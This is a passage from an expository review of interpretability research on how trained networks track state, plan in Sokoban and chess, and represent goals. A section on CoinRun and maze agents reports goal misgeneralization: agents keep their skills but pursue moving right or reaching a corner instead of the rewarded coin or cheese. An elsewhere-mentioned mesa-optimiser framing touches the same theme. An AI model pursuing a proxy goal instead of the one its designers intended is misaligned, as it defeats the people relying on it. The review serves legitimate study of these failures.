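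Before looking inside, they wrote down four algorithms and predicted what two kinds of test would find for each. The first was a linear probe for the current arrangement, which they call the state. In the second, a version of activation patching, they altered the first permutation of a sequence, restored the original activations at the first t positions of one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. This shows how far information about the first permutation has travelled along the sequence by that layer.

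| Algorithm | Share of T states readable after layer l | How far the first permutation's effect has travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: apply one permutation per layer | l/T | About l positions |
| Parallel: finish in a fixed number of layers | All, from some fixed layer onwards | Straight to the end, at that layer |
| Associative: double the group in each layer | 2^l/T | About 2^l positions |
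| Parity-associative: find the parity early, then the rest by doubling | 2^l/T, with parity readable much earlier | Parity straight to the end; the rest about 2^l positions |

After four layers, for instance, a probe should read 4 of 100 states in a sequential network and 16 in an associative one.

The parallel algorithm exists for S3 because every permutation of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, which one fixed swap may follow. An odd number of swaps reverses the direction of the rotations that come after them. If kᵢ is the rotation in permutation i, then

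total rotation = k₁ ± k₂ ± k₃ ± … (mod 3)

where each sign is plus if the number of swaps before that point is even and minus if it is odd. Constant-depth circuits can do this counting, so composing permutations in S3 is in TC⁰ and the complexity argument doesn't apply to it.

### What the networks learned

The trained networks fell into two clusters, one matching the associative algorithm and the other matching the parity-associative algorithm. In both clusters, as depth increased, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially and information about the first permutation moved exponentially further along the sequence. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation or the fully parallel algorithm for either S3 or S5.

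The networks' failure to learn the parallel algorithm is more informative than their failure to learn step-by-step simulation, at least for S3. The 160-million-parameter Pythia has 12 layers, so it couldn't have applied 100 permutations one layer at a time, but a few layers should be enough for the parallel algorithm on S3.

The parity-associative networks started with parity, which is easy to compute. In their early layers, some attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, as they would if the network were counting them. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, from six to three for S3 and from 120 to 60 for S5. A probe could recover the parity from fairly early layers of these networks, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative networks.

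In the parity-associative networks, the activations for the six S3 states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states at the corners of one triangular face and the three odd states at the corners of the other. The direction between the two faces encoded parity, and the position within a face distinguished its three states.

Patching supports the same division. At middle layers of these networks, restoring the original activations at the earlier positions recovered only part of the answer, and the remaining errors were in parity. The final position had already received its parity by those layers, so restoring the earlier positions could not change it.

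These tests narrow down how information moves through the network, but they don't identify a complete algorithm. Li and colleagues point out that their signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient. They also don't specify how a parity-associative network combines the remaining information once it has the parity. Different runs seem to represent this information differently, and the network's method for combining it may rely partly on memorised cases.

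Both kinds of network were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. The associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. In the parity-associative networks, parity was still accurate at lengths where the full state was already wrong, which is further evidence that the networks computed the two separately.

The difference appeared early in training. Associative networks improved at parity and state together, whereas parity-associative ones learned the parity for the whole sequence before they learned the state. Parity is hard for transformers to learn in other settings. These networks probably learned it readily because Li and colleagues trained them on the state after every permutation, so each sequence included short, easy cases as well as long ones.

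### Variation between runs and steering

Two copies of the same pretrained model could learn different algorithms just because they saw the training sequences in a different order. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative one. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm, while randomly initialized ones tended towards the parity-associative one. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. Networks trained on modular addition likewise learn more than one algorithm, so an analysis of a single run is weak evidence about what a task requires.

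Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by using an intermediate task. Models first trained to report only the parity of each state went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise preferred the associative one. Networks first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents always learned the associative algorithm. These documents used permutations as words, and each document drew on a few topics that favoured some words over others. Documents made of uniformly random permutations had no effect on the choice, so some structure in the documents must have mattered. Li and colleagues don't explain why this structure favours the associative algorithm.

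### Trying to force one composition per layer

In an informal experiment from June 2026, a researcher tried to make small transformers carry out one composition after another. The first attempt used chains of signs such as a = +1, b = −a, c = +b, d = −c, followed by a question about one of the variables. The network learned this task quickly by counting minus signs, which a single layer can do. This chain has two, so d = +1.

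Counting works because the order of the minus signs doesn't matter. The researcher therefore switched to D3, the three rotations and three reflections of an equilateral triangle, where order does matter. Composing two elements requires a table of 36 entries, whereas a table covering every sequence of six elements would need 6⁶ = 46,656, so a step-by-step method seemed to require much less memorisation.

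Standard transformers trained in the ordinary way, to predict every token, still didn't compose the elements in order. The researcher concluded that they had memorised all 46,656 cases. In one eight-layer network, the intermediate results never became readable above chance, and the final answer began to emerge by layer 3, which is too early for the network to have done six steps in sequence.

Two methods other than memorisation could also explain this. D3 has the same structure as S3, since each symmetry of a triangle is a permutation of its three corners, so the complexity argument doesn't cover it and a parallel method exists. The associative algorithm would need three layers for six elements, and the answer appeared at about that depth. Both methods could avoid computing the intermediate results the researcher looked for. Testing the network on sequences left out of training would help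 distinguish these methods from memorisation.

The researcher had more success by computing the loss only on the final answer. In ordinary training, each earlier position also had to predict the next token, which was often a random element. Answer-only training left those positions free to hold intermediate results. Standard transformers then sometimes learned a partly sequential method, though this varied from run to run. Two changes helped:

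- The training data gave more weight to longer compositions, in proportion to the square of their length.
- Some networks used the same weights in every layer. These usually learned the sequential method under answer-only training, even without the reweighted data, but not under ordinary training.

Once a network had learned the sequential method, the researcher could switch to ordinary training without losing it.

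To check one of these networks, the researcher applied the network's final output step to the activations after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. Counting layers from 0, the successive results became readable at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. This is close to one composition per layer, though the network apparently combined some steps. Deleting the activations at the layer where an intermediate result should first be needed ruined this network's accuracy, but not that of the network with ordinary training. Deleting them only after that layer left both networks near 100% accuracy. These tests are good evidence that the answer-only network used its intermediate results in order.

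Making order matter ruled out counting, but it didn't rule out grouping, because composition in D3 is still associative. The task didn't require a sequential method; the network learned one because of how the researcher trained it.

### Following objects between boxes

Language models trained on ordinary text face a looser version of state tracking whenever objects move in a story. Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied three such models, with up to 70 billion parameters, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). A prompt described the contents of seven boxes, gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with "Box 1 contains the".

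If a model updates its picture of the boxes as it reads, its activations at the end should contain the location of every object. Tang and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the last token's activations, and give detailed results for CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters. For objects that the prompt had mentioned, probes trained to predict each object's box were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, against about 50% by chance. That box's earlier contents were no easier to decode from earlier layers, so the model also didn't seem to work through the changes to the box layer by layer.

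They conclude that the models collect the relevant information in parallel once they know which box the question is about. Failed linear probes can't rule out a full record stored in some other form. But causal evidence about how the models handled removals also fits their conclusion.

CodeLlama seems to mark a removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name that object later. A probe could detect the tag at both the word for the object and the number of the box, with higher accuracy at the number. Tang and colleagues found that the model named the removed object again when they erased the tag at the object word, but that erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag that the model uses therefore records that an object was removed, but not which box it was in.

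In the original test, each object appeared in only one box, so removing it from every box always gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote new prompts on which the tag should cause mistakes. In one type, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but the model left it out.

| Share of prompts with the predicted mistake | CodeLlama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
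|---|---|---|
| Removing an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Removing one of two identical objects in different boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Removing an object, then putting it back elsewhere | 62% | 1% |

Like Pfungst's tests with Hans, these prompts made the models give the wrong answers that the proposed explanation predicted. Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the mistakes in the first two rows. This worked less well for objects that came back, presumably because the model also has to work out which instruction came last. The larger model's 1% in that row suggests it handles this order much better, so a single global tag can't be its whole method.

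*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies swaps. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the contents of R and S, then asked what is in R. It could rewrite its record of both boxes at the swap, or it could keep the original record and, when asked about R, look up what S contained at the start.

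Their interventions on four Gemma and Llama models support the second account. Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from its first mention, without passing through an updated record for Box R. Copying activations from another prompt at the full stop after the swap changed the answer for one box but did not carry over the whole new arrangement. Copying them at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the final position will contain the answer by the later layers however the model found it.

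For a more specific test, Oh and Demberg identified a group of attention heads in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that seemed to point to the right entry in the original list. They copied these heads' attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was in the first entry into the example above, where the answer was in the second. The logit for the rabbit, the object in the first entry, rose by 6.79. In a control prompt with different objects but the answer in the same place, copying the pattern raised the logit for the new object by only 0.26. It therefore seems that the heads carry a location and the model reads the object from the original list. Other models used somewhat different heads and signals, but most worked in a similar way overall.

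Pretrained models thus seem to work out a box's state mainly when asked about it. But neither box task requires composing a long sequence of permutations. In Tang and colleagues' prompts, every instruction names the object it affects, so the last instruction that mentions an object is enough to locate it. Oh and Demberg's main tests contain a single swap, so there is nothing to compose. If a prompt contained 20 swaps that never named the objects, a model that computed the state only after the question would have to combine all 20 in its remaining layers, and the limits on depth would matter again. Li and colleagues trained their models specifically to compose permutations, and they leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations in ordinary text.

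## Planning in game-playing networks: Sokoban and chess

Theorems about depth gave the state-tracking task a firm, if limited, basis. Nobody has proved anything comparable about games. Looking ahead helps a player of Sokoban or chess, but a network might also play well from a large stock of rules of thumb. Researchers often assume that strong play depends on looking ahead, and Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe model-based planning as "often thought to be necessary for deep, careful reasoning" in artificial agents. Without a proof, the case for planning in these games depends on experiments inside the networks, especially causal interventions.

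In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the problem is apparent. The networks discussed here mostly played on 8×8 grids with four boxes and four targets, in a new layout each time, so they couldn't memorise solutions.

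Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. This result concerns the hardest cases among levels of unlimited size, so it does not prove that the game requires planning. It may imply that a small network must fail on some levels, but not that the network plans on the levels it solves.

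### A network with no built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network plays, receives rewards and penalties, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Unlike a model-based system, the networks that Guez and colleagues favoured had no model to predict what each action would do and no planning procedure to try out actions in such a model before choosing one.

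Their main design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square. Each layer updates a square's activations from those of the squares around it. The standard version runs through its three layers three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The network keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation from one move to the next.

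Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra thinking time. The DRC solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps of training. To test the effect of extra time, they made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. The board doesn't change during the wait, so a network that had finished its computation on the first step shouldn't improve.

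Their comparisons also count against the idea that Sokoban requires a built-in planner. A system that explicitly simulated future moves solved 84% of the levels, while a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. The ResNet may still have planned, since a deep network might do so within one forward pass. The benefit of waiting is also inconclusive evidence of planning, because the DRC's memory starts empty and may need a few updates to take in the whole board.

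### Decoding a plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They guessed that the network would store a plan as separate facts about each square, and trained linear probes for two of them:

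- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction it will next arrive;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction the next push will go.

Each probe outputs "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". If a box has to go two squares right and then one down, the correct labels for the second probe are "right", "right" and "down" along the route and "never" elsewhere. Bush and colleagues obtained the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

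The probes read only the 32 activations that one layer stores for the square in question, yet they predicted the future far better than probes that read the board directly. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores these predictions at the squares they concern.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Over the first few ticks, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious but impossible one. In others, the network reassigned boxes to different targets.

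They take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This is the least well supported of their three criteria, because the evidence is selected examples, and a route could change without the network having predicted where it led. Their evidence that plans improve with time is more systematic. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent wait for five steps, and the probes' predictions of its later behavior grew more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time the two kinds of prediction became readable.

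Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on the plan by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Each probe has a vector for each of its five answers, and adding that vector to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent.

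| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, so merely disturbing the short route can send the agent another way, but the trained vectors worked much more often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, although they had altered only the first square of that route.

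Hand-built levels are an easy test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made similar changes in about 24,000 situations from ordinary hard levels. Changing the predicted direction of a box had the intended effect in 49% of cases. The network often did not make a push that would have left a box stuck, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own predicted direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the looser measure.

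### Pacing to gain time

The DRC also gives itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles occur in the first few steps of a level, when a push could do the most damage.

They tested whether the network was using the time spent circling to plan. Its decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and these networks often stood still instead of circling.

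This is better evidence than the benefit of waiting is on its own, because it connects the extra time to changes in the plan. It also helps explain the benefit. In levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one value for every square, and many of these channels correspond directly to a direction of movement. A high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

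Suppose a box stands in column 1 of an open row and its target is in column 5. The agent has to push the box right from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network builds the route like this:

1. Weights that read the board activate "push right" at the box, in column 1, and next to the target, in column 4.
2. Weights that connect neighbouring squares extend the route forwards from column 1 to column 2, and backwards from column 4 to column 3. The two halves now meet.
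3. Negative signals at the target stop the route from continuing past it.

If a wall blocks the row, negative values spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can take over. Other weights let a route turn a corner by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. When two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

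They identified 59 channels that carry routes. Erasing what these channels stored from one step to the next lowered the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered that share by 41 points. Direct changes to the box channels redirected the agent slightly more often than the earlier probes had. Direct changes to the agent channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the probes.

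The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. This probably explains why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent so reliably, since their levels for that test had it walk a long way before reaching any boxes.

Whether this process is search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a system as searching only if it generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and chooses the best, and they concluded with low confidence that the DRC doesn't. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the levels on which the network needed more thinking time weren't those on which a standard search program had to examine more positions. The later work strengthens the case for search because it found competing routes and a mechanism that picks one. But the network doesn't seem to compare the routes' lengths, and it tends to pick short ones because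 they connect a box to a target sooner. As in the path merging that Saparov and colleagues proposed for graphs, routes grow everywhere at once.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. That description seems fair only if competition between candidate routes counts as optimisation. Their account leaves 21 channels unexplained, though they found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

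### Looking ahead in chess

Chess engines usually search explicitly. Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while a separate program explores possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the part of the network that suggests moves, without the search program. This part is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

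In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. After the pawn takes the knight, White moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move looks like a blunder to a player who doesn't consider the rook. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

They expected the network to look ahead only in difficult positions, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. Of the rest, they kept the ones that Leela itself solved, about 22,500. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker version's output hardly did. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

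In layer 10, copying the activations at the third move's destination, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

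Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. In the example, Jenner and colleagues would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook would attack afterwards. On puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

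A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

These results come from a narrow selection of positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure was 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own, which is odd if the network works through the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reply may be too obvious to matter. They claim look-ahead exists in some positions, but leave open how often it determines Leela's moves.

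### Longer lines and overruled solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Disturbing the fifth move's destination changed the network's choice in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which moves shared a square. The seventh move seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe found its destination with low accuracy, though it did better than a probe on a random network. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information from the fifth move in some puzzles, which suggests the network reuses a mechanism for moves at different distances.

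Cruz also examined 609 positions with two about equally good lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is some evidence that Leela weighs alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that Leela reasons in parallel. That finding is based on a version of Leela's computation broken down into sparser, more readable parts.

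Even when the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move from a middle or late layer was correct but the final output was wrong. The evidence of look-ahead was similar to that in solved puzzles, but somewhat weaker. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

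Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety in the last layers. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. But on a general set of puzzles, the changed network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The change therefore seems to work partly by favouring aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. Still, their results show that a move's correctness is poor evidence of whether the network looked ahead or whether looking ahead decided the move.

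### Grandmaster chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the judgements of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. To play, the transformer scores each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest score, without exploring any continuations.

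The chess network, which doesn't search during play, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Stockfish, which does search, solved 99.8% with 0.05 seconds for each legal move, so search during play still helps, though a player can be very strong without it.

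This result refutes the claim that grandmaster play requires an explicit search program during the game, but it doesn't establish that the network has no internal search. The training values came from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The network may have learned to reproduce part of that search, or to recognize features of a position that tend to go with a good result. Leela's move-choosing network also learned from the results of search. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the one trained on Stockfish's values may look ahead too.

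A network's moves alone can't show whether it plans ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a network that finds a famous long king walk played by the grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could have calculated the walk or recognised a type of position in which the king should advance.

### Could a decoded future move be a habit?

A probe might predict a network's later moves because they follow regularly from the present position, even if the network hasn't planned them. Similarly, a passenger who knows a driver's usual route to work can predict a turn several streets early, even if the driver isn't thinking about it yet. As we saw in the two-step task, habitual behavior can look like planning.

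Comparisons with random networks and with probes that read the board rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the probe works out the later moves itself. The network could still be using breadcrumbs, which are features that help with the present move and happen to predict later ones.

Interventions are a better reply, because in both games disturbing the representation of the later move affects the present choice. That shouldn't happen if the later move were merely predictable. But Leela might have learned a single pattern, such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4". Information at h4 would then matter even if the network never treated the rook's move as a later step. The effect of blocking what the rook could do from h4 is harder to explain this way, but a detailed enough pattern might include that too. Cruz acknowledges that the chess experiments can't definitively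 separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The evidence from Sokoban is stronger than the evidence from chess for two reasons. First, Bush and colleagues could insert a different plan and predict the agent's new route, whereas most of the chess interventions only make the correct move less likely. Second, Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights that extend a route. The same weights apply at every square, so they also work on layouts that weren't in the training data. Strengthening them by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level, which would be hard to explain if the network had only learned habits tied to familiar layouts.

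I think this is enough to say that the DRC plans, at least in the sense of building a route and following it. The evidence for Leela supports a more limited conclusion, that in some tactical positions information about a later move helps determine the first. A stronger test would be to write a different third move into Leela's activations and see whether Leela switches to the first move that prepares for it.

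## Goal representation: mazes, moved goals and a theorem

The Sokoban and chess networks had the same goal in every game. A network doesn't need to represent a goal that never changes, because training can build that goal into fixed behavior. A designer therefore has to vary the goal to make a network represent it.

Suppose an agent that sees only its current square walks down a corridor one square wide to a junction with an exit on each side. If the reward is always behind the left exit, the agent can just walk to the end and turn left. Now suppose the reward is placed behind one of the two exits at random in each episode, and a lamp on the first square shows which one. The junction looks the same wherever the reward is, so the agent has to carry one bit of information from the lamp to the junction, or it will be right only half the time. With eight equally likely exits, it would need three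 bits.

The corridor has to be narrow, because in a wide one the agent could walk along the left or right wall, depending on the lamp, and turn towards that wall at the end. Its position would then store the bit, and the network would need no memory. A transformer that can still attend to the first observation doesn't need to carry the bit forward either.

Even an agent that carries the bit may not have a goal that guides planning. It could immediately turn the lamp's signal into the instruction "turn left" and store only that. To check, we could block the short way to the left exit and open a detour that starts with a right turn. An agent that stored only the instruction would walk into the barrier, while one that represents the exit and the layout could take the detour. If training had included such detours, the agent could have learned a separate response to each one.

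### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, but moving right always led to it, so the training reward could not distinguish seeking the coin from moving right.

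When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin on 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it on 55.5%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

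The agents might also have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through it. In all 114 episodes where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, instead gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

Agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

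In mazes, the goal's position had to vary more before agents stopped relying on it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to find it by location. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases). Moving the goal had prevented a habit based on location, but the agent could still learn to pursue either the line's colour or its shape.

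### Editing the location of the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network receives the whole maze as input at every step, so it doesn't need to store the cheese's location between steps.

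When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often reached a junction where one path led to the cheese and another to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner would go by the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls, but this network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

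The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them visually and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. The preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, though not entirely.

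They could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to the target, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

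In a further experiment, they computed how the cheese changes the network's activations. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. The network therefore doesn't seem to have a simple variable for each goal that can be raised or lowered to strengthen or weaken that goal.

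These edits are good causal evidence that the network uses the cheese's location, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The channels might supply a destination to a route-planning process like the one in the Sokoban network, or they might just trigger learned reactions to the cheese's location. The influence of straight-line distance suggests that reactions play some part.

### Maps in maze-solving transformers

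Other researchers trained transformers to write out the path through a maze, given its connections, a start and a target. The target changes from maze to maze, so the network has to use it to find the path. The mazes have no loops, which makes the task much like finding a path in a tree.

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could decode which walls were present. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used training mazes of 5×5 or 6×6 placed inside a 7×7 grid. The networks saw every coordinate in training but no full 7×7 maze, which left that size for testing. According to a summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the activations at a single token can hold a maze's connections, and some attention heads specialise in linking adjacent squares.

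These findings are mostly about the maze's layout rather than the goal. The prompt lists the maze's connections, so a probe that finds them doesn't show that the network plans with them. "World model" here also means a representation of how things currently are, while in reinforcement learning it usually means a model that predicts what each action will do.

### Many goals require a predictive model

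*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many different goals must, in a precise but limited sense, contain a predictive model of its environment. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The predictive model is the full list of these probabilities.

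A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and picks actions without randomness. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

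The theorem gives a way to compute an estimate P̂ of every probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. Reducing this bound tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as deep. For a rare event with P = 0.01 and the same δ and n, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without having learned that rare events are possible.

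### Reading probabilities from bets

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a lever in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.7. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take action a first, then press the lever ten times and see the door open at most r times;
- take action b first, then press the lever ten times and see the door open more than r times.

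The agent can always get back to the room, so its chance of success depends only on the lever and on which bet it chose.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

A perfect agent switches from b to a at r = 7, so we can estimate the probability as 7/10 without touching the lever. Repeating this for each state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

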